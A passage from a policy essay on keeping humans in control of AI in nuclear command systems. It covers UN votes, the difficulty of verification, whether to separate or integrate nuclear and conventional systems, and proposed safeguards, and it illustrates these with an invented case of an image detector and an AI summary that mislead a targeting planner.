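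It would also depend on what counts as involvement. An officer typed the request and forwarded the result, and several others read it. That is plenty of human involvement under a loose interpretation, but a stricter one would require someone to have compared the summary with the 40 reports behind it. Governments haven't said which interpretation they use. The clearest violation would be software that sent its assessment to the president's emergency conference before anyone had looked at it, and even then an official might argue that the advisers at the conference were the humans in the loop.

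The meaning of the promises can also vary between countries. Su and colleagues note that "human control" might mean a human in the loop to one government and a human on the loop to another. The term NC3 varies too. In the United States, it includes the infrastructure for monitoring events and planning, while in China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems. Both governments could sincerely promise to keep people in control of NC3 and mean different things.

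### A missing sentence and a proposed ban

The United States once tried to get many more countries to accept the broad wording. The State Department's original draft of a political declaration on responsible military AI recommended human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. According to Shanahan, the final version omits this sentence and any other reference to nuclear weapons. The department may have wanted to attract signatures from countries without nuclear weapons, or from nuclear-armed ones that disliked the wording. Shanahan takes the omission as a sign that governments agree in principle more than in practice.

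US law has also stayed narrow. Section 1638 is a statement of policy, and its "should not" gives officials more room than "shall not" would. The Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would go further and ban AI launch decisions, and a future president would find that ban harder to drop than a sentence in a report to NPT members. But the ban would cover only the launch decision, and the draft's record-keeping rules for target selection might do more to expose errors in the information.

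### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025, after consultations that began in July. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved Mexico's draft resolution on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

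Six of the nine states that opposed the resolution have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China abstained.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urged nuclear weapon states to publish policies stating explicitly that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to tell other countries how they put these policies into practice, as far as national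 security allows. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, even when they use the word "demands".

The demand covers whole systems, so it would apply to AI that filters missile warnings. It probably wouldn't apply to the summary in the example, because a language model at a regional headquarters isn't part of nuclear command. The Assembly expressed concern in the preamble about AI that produces "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs", but it asked governments to act only in the later paragraphs.

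In its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), France explained on behalf of all three western governments why they had opposed the text, which demanded human control. It objected that the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated the three governments' 2022 promise to maintain human control in informing and executing decisions.

Their complaint about balance had some basis. The Assembly mainly mentioned benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and didn't discuss whether AI could reduce false alarms. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland and Australia voted in favour but also wanted more on how AI could help. Switzerland added that the text had too little on what human control means for nuclear weapons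 in particular.

However, lack of balance seems a better reason to abstain than to vote no. The three governments may also have disliked the request to explain how they apply their policies, or the resolution's opening statement that total elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. They objected to disarmament language in several other resolutions that day.

Russia raised more fundamental objections, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that countries, mainly those with nuclear weapons, should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of strategic stability as a whole. The delegate also called the resolution premature because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant.

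Russia was right about the definitions, but the resolution asked countries to develop "common understandings", which is a reasonable way to get them. Limiting the discussion to nuclear-armed states would make it easier to share sensitive details, but those states aren't holding sustained talks on the subject. Egypt, by contrast, complained that the sponsors had made the text much less ambitious in order to find common ground, and that the nuclear weapon states had rejected it anyway.

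A wider resolution on military AI won much more support, passing by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. In the United States' *Explanation of vote After the vote*, the Trump administration said that it would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI" and preferred to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first such UN gathering.

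The 2026 NPT review conference doesn't seem to have produced common rules either. The United States, Russia and France described their own policies in reports for the conference, but in July the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the nuclear weapon states had also failed to hold sustained discussions on how to apply and enforce the human-in-the-loop principle.

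In the latest appeal, on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026)). None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, so the appeal adds political pressure but no new commitment from a nuclear-armed state.

### Why software is hard to inspect

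Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. A missile silo takes months to build, satellites can photograph it, and inspectors can visit it. A program that recommends targets can run on an ordinary server, which looks the same from the outside with or without it. Engineers can remove the program before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

Inspectors would also have to search a lot of equipment. By some estimates, US nuclear command has about 250 systems. If one of them contained a forbidden program and inspectors could examine ten at random, they would have a 4% chance of picking that system. Cheating on missile numbers is easier to catch, because a country usually needs many extra missiles to gain much from it. If 25 of 250 silos held forbidden missiles, inspectors checking ten silos at random would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one.

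The inspectors would then have to recognise what they had found. They could take a digital fingerprint of an approved program and later compare it with the program on the same computer. This would reveal any change to that copy, but not what other computers were running. If the program was a neural network, inspectors might not be able to tell how it would behave in a crisis, even if they could examine its full contents.

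No government is likely to allow such a search anyway. The code and network plans that would prove compliance would also help an enemy intercept a launch order or block a missile warning. Even inspecting weapons is politically difficult now. The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. In 2025 both countries opposed a UN proposal for a group of experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. The United States objected to the cost, and Russia didn't want to develop verification methods separately from a specific agreement.

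Even full access to the software wouldn't show whether a person was in control. An inspector who saw an officer read an assessment, pause and approve it couldn't tell whether the officer had compared sources or simply approved everything. To find out, the inspector would need records of many decisions, including how often officers had rejected the software's advice and whether they had been right to do so. Those records would be among the most secret that a nuclear command has.

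### What unverified promises can still do

Governments have kept some promises that nobody could check and broken others. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without any inspections. They and the new Russian government carried out most of the withdrawals, although US officials later accused Russia of not finishing. However, the Soviet Union had also joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

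A government's interests help explain which promises it will keep. Leaders have strong reasons not to let software launch nuclear weapons, because a fault could destroy their country and they would be giving up their most important power. Rivals can therefore find a promise to leave the launch decision to people fairly believable, even without inspections. A promise to have people check the information behind that decision is harder to keep. If a president has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning, a three-minute check takes almost a third of that time. A government that suspects its rival of skipping the check may be tempted to skip it too.

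Even so, a public promise can reduce the pressure to copy a rival. Shanahan warns that even the belief that a country is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. If Chinese officials repeat that people will make these decisions, American officials who oppose automation can cite those statements when others argue that China must be automating. The statements would be more persuasive if they gave details, such as which actions always require a person and what happens if that person can't be reached.

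Promises can also matter inside a government. A STRATCOM officer who thinks a new tool leaves too little time for checking can cite the US promise about "informing" decisions when objecting to it. Members of Congress can ask the Pentagon which actions the promise covers and who tests whether the checks work. A government that had promised human control would also find it awkward to threaten automatic nuclear attack, as Russia did in the survey of British politicians.

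A narrow promise can also make people think that governments have solved a larger problem. Shanahan makes this criticism of the consensus on launch decisions. He finds the consensus encouraging but thinks it has overshadowed AI's effect on what leaders believe. If a legislator asks whether AI-written intelligence could mislead the president, an official can truthfully reply that a human will always make the decision, which sounds reassuring but doesn't answer the question.

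## Can the systems be kept separate?

Keeping nuclear command separate from conventional systems and their AI can mean running the two missions on different computers, relying on different data, or assigning different people to the work. It can also mean making sure that another country, such as China, can tell a nuclear bomber from a conventional one. A country can have any of these kinds of separation without the others, and each prevents a different problem.

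In the invented crisis, a detector in the Maven Smart System (MSS) mistakes twelve lorries for mobile missile launchers, and a language model's summary leaves out a specialist's doubts. Suppose the summary reaches a planner at STRATCOM who is revising an option for a strike on the launchers' base. The planner moves the aimpoints from the base to the road and tells the commander that little time is left to hit the launchers before they scatter, but the real launchers are still in the base. STRATCOM hasn't confirmed that it uses MSS, but the planner wouldn't need an account, because the summary could arrive by email.

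### Four kinds of separation

Separate equipment would mean giving nuclear command its own computers, communication links and satellites, with no electronic connection to conventional systems. This isolation is called an air gap. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop suggested air gaps as a way to stop AI agents from spreading into other systems. An air gap would also make it much harder for an intruder who broke into MSS to reach a launch system. But people still have to carry files across the gap, and attackers can exploit that. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached the plant's isolated computers on a memory stick. The planner could also still read the summary on one screen and type its conclusion into another. The main drawbacks of separate equipment are duplicate satellites, slower security updates and fewer routes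 for sending an order during an attack.

Separate data and models would come closer to solving the planner's problem. STRATCOM would train its own image detector and keep its own database of launchers, so a mistake in MSS would be less likely to reappear there. But both detectors would probably still use images from the same satellites. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) already uses machine learning for much of its first look at satellite images. He adds that these images underlie much US nuclear and conventional targeting. To avoid relying on NGA's machine learning, STRATCOM would need its own people to examine unprocessed images. Photographs of Chinese launchers outside their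 bases are also probably scarce, and dividing them between two teams could leave both with a worse detector.

With separate staff and procedures, the people who prepare nuclear options would form their own view of the adversary and wouldn't also work on the conventional campaign. This would prevent an analyst who has spent the night accepting hundreds of flags, at a minute each, from judging evidence for a nuclear plan by the same standard. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five people, so 20 extra desks would need about 100 analysts, whom every other command also wants. The United States already vets people with nuclear duties through its Personnel Reliability Program. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in another essay for the Federation of American Scientists, expects the programme to grow as AI spreads into nuclear command. The programme wouldn't normally cover the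 regional officer who asked for the summary. A nuclear staff that stopped following the conventional war would also be more likely to misunderstand it.

Visible separation would require nuclear and conventional forces to use different bases, aircraft and satellites that an adversary could tell apart. The United States did a little of this under New START, its expired arms treaty with Russia, by removing the equipment for nuclear weapons from some of its B-52 bombers and letting Russian inspectors check the work. From a distance the converted aircraft look much like the others, so China would learn little from the change in a crisis. Clearer differences would also show an enemy exactly what to attack to weaken US nuclear forces. This kind of separation wouldn't help the planner, but it would make Chinese officers less likely to mistake a conventional raid for a nuclear one.

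### The case for full separation

Nobody can undo a nuclear strike, so a slow command system that never issues a false order is better than a fast one that might. Keeping the systems separate also doesn't require predicting how AI will fail, which even its developers do badly. Separation is easy to enforce within one's own forces, since an inspector can see whether a cable connects two machines. Shanahan suggests that AI in nuclear operations may be as strong a case as any for the precautionary principle, which calls for holding back when the possible harm is extreme and the odds are uncertain. But Shanahan doesn't recommend full separation.

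Separation is difficult because nuclear command needs to know what is happening in the world. A president who asked STRATCOM about China's missile forces wouldn't accept an answer that ignored a month of conventional intelligence. AI also arrives in ordinary software without anyone deciding to adopt it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that staff in nuclear command almost certainly write reports with word processors that suggest the rest of a word. A background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that AI may blend into core nuclear systems "by default" as more basic computing comes to depend on it.

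Supporters of separation could instead propose isolating only the equipment that authenticates and sends launch orders, the locks on the weapons, and the raw readings from missile-warning sensors. The workshop's organisers recommended something similar, keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts. This seems achievable, since much of that equipment is old and the Pentagon is still designing its replacement. It would protect well against a false launch order, but it wouldn't change what the planner believes about the twelve lorries.

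### The case for integration

Supporters of integration worry more about a president who has too little information or can't reach the forces. Lieutenant General Gebara's call for more message routes addresses the second problem. General Cotton went further, telling a 2024 conference that AI and data analysis could strengthen deterrence by helping to fuse nuclear and conventional operations and speed up data-sharing with allies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*.

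This argument matters more if a nuclear war is likely to start small. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation. A president considering such an option would want to know where US forces were and whether a conventional strike could achieve the same goal. A nuclear staff without information about conventional forces might recommend using a nuclear weapon because it didn't know about the alternative.

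Old information can be dangerous too. If a launcher moves at random times, once every 12 hours on average, a location recorded an hour ago has a 92% chance of still being right. After a day, the chance falls to about 14%. A planner who gets updates once a day would therefore usually target a place the launcher has already left.

But a fast connection carries false reports as quickly as true ones. If the summary took a day to reach STRATCOM, the specialist might see it first and object. A panellist at the Federation's 2026 roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy and other human contact. Hays also warns that automation could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first report.

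Cotton and Gebara could fairly answer that they never proposed to automate everything, but they would then be accepting that the connection needs limits. There is a good case for integration that adds message routes and lets nuclear planners see the conventional picture, but a much weaker one for software that changes nuclear plans whenever that picture changes. The claim about deterrence is hard to test because there is no evidence on whether Chinese or Russian leaders would be more cautious if STRATCOM got its data in minutes instead of hours.

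### Do the critics overstate the danger?

Long thinks films strongly influence popular fears about AI and nuclear weapons. Long writes that using machine learning on targeting images "has not produced risky results" and may even prevent mistakes like the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In missile warning, Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's partly automated system.

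Long also asks at what point a decision aid becomes dangerous. The president's handbook of nuclear options is a paper binder, and putting the same pages on a tablet might change very little. The tablet could then link to other databases, offer information that the president seemed to be looking for, and finally recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably be riskier than the one before.

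The good record so far is weak evidence, because no president has faced a nuclear crisis with these tools. Long also wrote before the war with Iran. In the strike on the school in Minab, as in the Belgrade bombing, officials seem to have relied on outdated information about a building. US forces had MSS at the time of the Minab strike.

Long's own proposals include using AI to quickly add intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness to the assessment of a possible attack. This could let a false report into missile warning. Suppose officers put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, then see an ambiguous sensor reading that is 20 times as likely during a real attack as without one. They should raise their estimate to about 2%. If the report of twelve dispersed launchers had already raised their initial estimate to 1%, the same reading would raise it to about 17%. Testing only the sensors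 would not reveal the report's effect.

Long argues persuasively against the fear that a computer will start a war by itself, but largely doesn't address the indirect ways AI could lead to one. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the gravest risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and increasingly acts on their behalf. AI Frontiers accepts parts of both views, arguing that governments won't delegate a launch to machines, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

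### Limited connection and the Firebreaks project

Many specialists want nuclear staff to keep using conventional information, with strict controls at the points where it enters their work. Shanahan would begin with studies of which conventional systems influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely influences to the most dangerous. Teams would then try to make those systems fail, and officials would restrict or ban AI wherever the combined effects looked too harmful.

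The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working on a set of controls in a project called "Firebreaks", named after the strips of land cleared to stop forest fires from spreading. The European Leadership Network's project description, *Firebreaks*, describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to develop a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same policies would work there. The description does not name the policies.

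Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks about automated firebreaks in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors to check their practices. The Federation of American Scientists uses "firebreak" to mean an administrative rule that a tool approved for a support task may not move to a riskier one without new review, testing and authorisation.

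Under the Federation's rule, someone would have to ask whether anyone had approved MSS summaries for nuclear planning. An automated firebreak might instead stop an AI agent from changing the aimpoints itself. Blocking messages to nuclear units is easy to program, but it is much harder to write software that recognises when Chinese leaders would see a conventional strike as an attack on their nuclear forces. That software would probably need a list of sensitive sites.

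Limited connection keeps most of the benefits and concentrates effort where a mistake would matter most, but it depends on people following procedures when they are tired and in a hurry. Any map of the connections will also go out of date quickly, given that the number of MSS users doubled between January and September 2026. Tracing the connections backwards from the nuclear end would help. If a briefing rests on 20 important claims and each passed through four steps, there are 80 steps to check, which is far more manageable than studying every conventional system that might matter.

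Limited connection is the most defensible of the three positions, because full separation would leave leaders uninformed and close integration would spread errors too easily. But how well it would work depends on the details of its controls, which its supporters have described much less precisely than engineers describe an air gap. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that international cooperative agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

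### One-way links and labels

A one-way data link, or data diode, physically prevents information from flowing backwards. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Missile-warning sensors could send data through such a link to conventional troops, and an intruder in the troops' network would have no path back to the sensors.

The planner needs information to flow the other way, into STRATCOM. A one-way link inwards would stop secret war plans from leaking out, but it would still let the false summary in. The receiving side also can't confirm that a file arrived, so the sender has to send it more than once. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a million, provided that the losses are independent. A more serious problem is that the planner couldn't use the link to request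 the original satellite image behind the summary. Unless the sender includes the image and all 40 reports, the link will make the mistake harder to catch.

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. In the example, the planner would learn from a disclosure label that a language model wrote the summary and that a detector first identified the launchers, and would then have a reason to look at the image.

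That works only if the label stays with the fact. If staff keep the label 80% of the time when they copy a fact into another document, it has a 41% chance of still being there after four copies. Software that kept it 99% of the time would raise this to 96%. A plain "AI-assisted" label will also become useless once nearly every report has one. A more helpful label would state what the AI did, what a person checked, and who disagreed. For the twelve launchers, it might read: "Detected by software in one image. Analyst review took one minute. Brigade specialist doubts the identification."

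### A channel without AI

STRATCOM could also have a small team judge the same events without machine detection or AI summaries. The team would look at original images, speak directly to specialists, and reach its conclusion before seeing the one from MSS. Officers already do something similar for missile warnings when they telephone the sensor sites.

If such a team had ten analysts who each studied 50 images a day, it could cover 500 images, perhaps 20 of each of 25 important sites. That is a tiny fraction of what satellites collect, but China and Russia have a limited number of nuclear bases, and false reports about those would be the most dangerous. In the example, an analyst who measured the vehicles would have a good chance of recognising them as lorries.

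The team would have to do this work every day, because analysts who had never worked without a detector couldn't suddenly start during a crisis. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that people lose skills as they come to rely on machines. The team also wouldn't be fully independent of MSS, since a good decoy could fool both if they used the same photograph.

### Bans on particular uses

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is the easiest to justify, but it wouldn't affect the planner. Deciding what else to prohibit is harder. In a table of risks, Hays rates an AI-directed strike without human authorisation as high risk, and software that sorts and prioritises information in command centres as medium risk. The summary belongs in the medium-risk group, although it could contribute to a disaster in the high-risk group.

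*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists features of lower-risk uses, including time for human review, clear ways to evaluate the result, and the ability to isolate a failure. A language-model summary for peacetime planning has at least the first of these, because staff have months to read the sources, but the same summary may not have it during a war. STRATCOM could therefore allow such summaries in routine planning and ban them as the sole basis for changing a nuclear option in a crisis. Staff would then lose a familiar tool when they are busiest, so they would need to practise without it.

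A rule at STRATCOM also can't control why someone elsewhere wrote a summary. The regional officer had a legitimate conventional use for it, and it may look like any other intelligence report by the time the planner reads it, so a ban of this kind depends on labels.

An international ban would face the verification problems described in the previous section. Perry World House thinks a further obstacle, the speed of technical change, is often overstated. It argues that what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which they do slowly. That is a fair description of nuclear command but less so of MSS. Perry World House also notes that commercial testing standards are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a secret programme.

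### Testing the whole chain

The image detector, the language model and the planning software could each pass their own tests and still together cause the planner's mistake. To test the whole chain, evaluators would place a false launcher in the images during an exercise and record what the analyst, the regional officer and the planner did with it. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software and its users.

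The memo proposes that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office carry out these assessments with STRATCOM. But the March 2026 reorganisation made that office responsible for MSS, so it would be assessing its own product. An independent office should run the assessments instead, with STRATCOM supplying the planners.

Showing that the whole chain rarely fails would take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of planted errors reach a nuclear plan, testers would need about 300 trials without a failure. With three planted errors per exercise, that means 100 exercises, and any major software update might require repeating them. Finding a weak step is much easier. If analysts accept false launchers half the time, there is only a 0.1% chance that they would make no such mistake in ten trials. Shanahan adds that no current model or simulation can capture the entire nuclear command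 system in a real crisis, so even good results would leave some doubt.

### More time to decide

A commander could forbid any change to a nuclear option until a second, independent source confirms the reason for it. If a suitable satellite passes over the Chinese base every three hours, the planner would wait at most that long for another look. If the launchers really had left, they would be much harder to find three hours later. Waiting still seems worth it, because the strike might never happen and a wrong aimpoint would make it useless.

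Leaders have much less time to decide after a missile warning. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that a country without missiles in silos would have no need to launch on a false warning, though it takes no position on whether to remove them. Either change would give leaders more time without adding AI.

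The usual objection, that slower retaliation weakens deterrence, is stronger for China than for the United States because China's submarines are easier to find. Extra time also helps only if leaders use it to check the information they have. A commander who spends three extra hours reading more AI summaries of the same image will become more confident without learning anything new.

### Agreements not to attack nuclear command

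Countries could also agree to leave each other's nuclear command posts, warning sensors and communications alone. A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent. The two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every January. The agreement covers places such as reactors and fuel plants but doesn't mention command centres. According to Kimball, India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war.

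Violations of such an agreement would be much easier to see than violations of a promise about software, because a bombed radar is visible to everyone. The agreement would be harder to enforce against hacking, since the victim may not find the intruder or may not know who it was. The larger obstacle is that nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. China would have to leave alone the satellites that warn US air bases of its missiles, and the United States would have to accept similar limits. Each side would also be tempted to put its most valuable conventional headquarters on the protected list.

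A narrower agreement might cover only missile-warning satellites in high orbits and a short list of ground radars. US commanders could then enter these in MSS as off-limits to strikes, which would give an automated firebreak the list it needs. Smaller steps might come first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which the State Department sponsored, proposes confidence-building measures, and participants in the Federation's 2026 roundtable favoured starting with small areas of agreement.

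### Which pathways stay open

The table applies each safeguard to the false report about the launchers.

| Safeguard | Effect on the planner's mistake | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link | None, because the report travels in the permitted direction | False information |
| Label | Gives the planner a reason to open the original image | Facts that lose their label |
| Channel without AI | Would probably identify the lorries | Decoys that fool people, and sites the team doesn't watch |
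| Ban on AI summaries as sole basis | Stops the change if the planner knows that AI wrote the summary | Claims that arrive by telephone or in a briefing |
| Test of the whole chain | Shows in advance which step is weak | Crises unlike the exercise |
| More time | Allows a second image before the plan changes | The minutes after a missile warning |
| No-attack agreement | None | Anything short of an attack |

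With all of these in place, the planner would probably catch the mistake. The most useful combination for this case is a detailed label, a team that works without AI, and a rule that gives the team time to disagree. None of the three requires new technology or a treaty, and STRATCOM could try them on a few important sites before extending them to others.

Labelling reports that AI helped to write would leave other pathways open, because a label cannot warn about a report that was never written. If the detector had missed real launchers on another road, the planner would have received no summary, and the lack of one would have suggested that the road was clear. The team without AI might have noticed the launchers, but only if that road was among its 25 sites.

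Detections could also reach the planner through allies. NATO has its own version of MSS, and a European officer could pass on one of its detections in a conversation or a national intelligence report. US labelling rules wouldn't apply, and the planner might treat the report as independent confirmation of what MSS had already shown.

Safeguards at STRATCOM also don't affect the president's impressions of the war. Before anyone at STRATCOM opened a plan, weeks of briefings that drew on MSS might have convinced a president that China was preparing its nuclear forces. A correction about one convoy wouldn't undo that belief, especially if nobody knew which briefings had helped to form it.

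Finally, no rule about American information can control how Chinese leaders interpret a fast conventional campaign, even when every US assessment is correct. The campaign's commanders are best placed to reduce that risk, but none of these safeguards applies to them.
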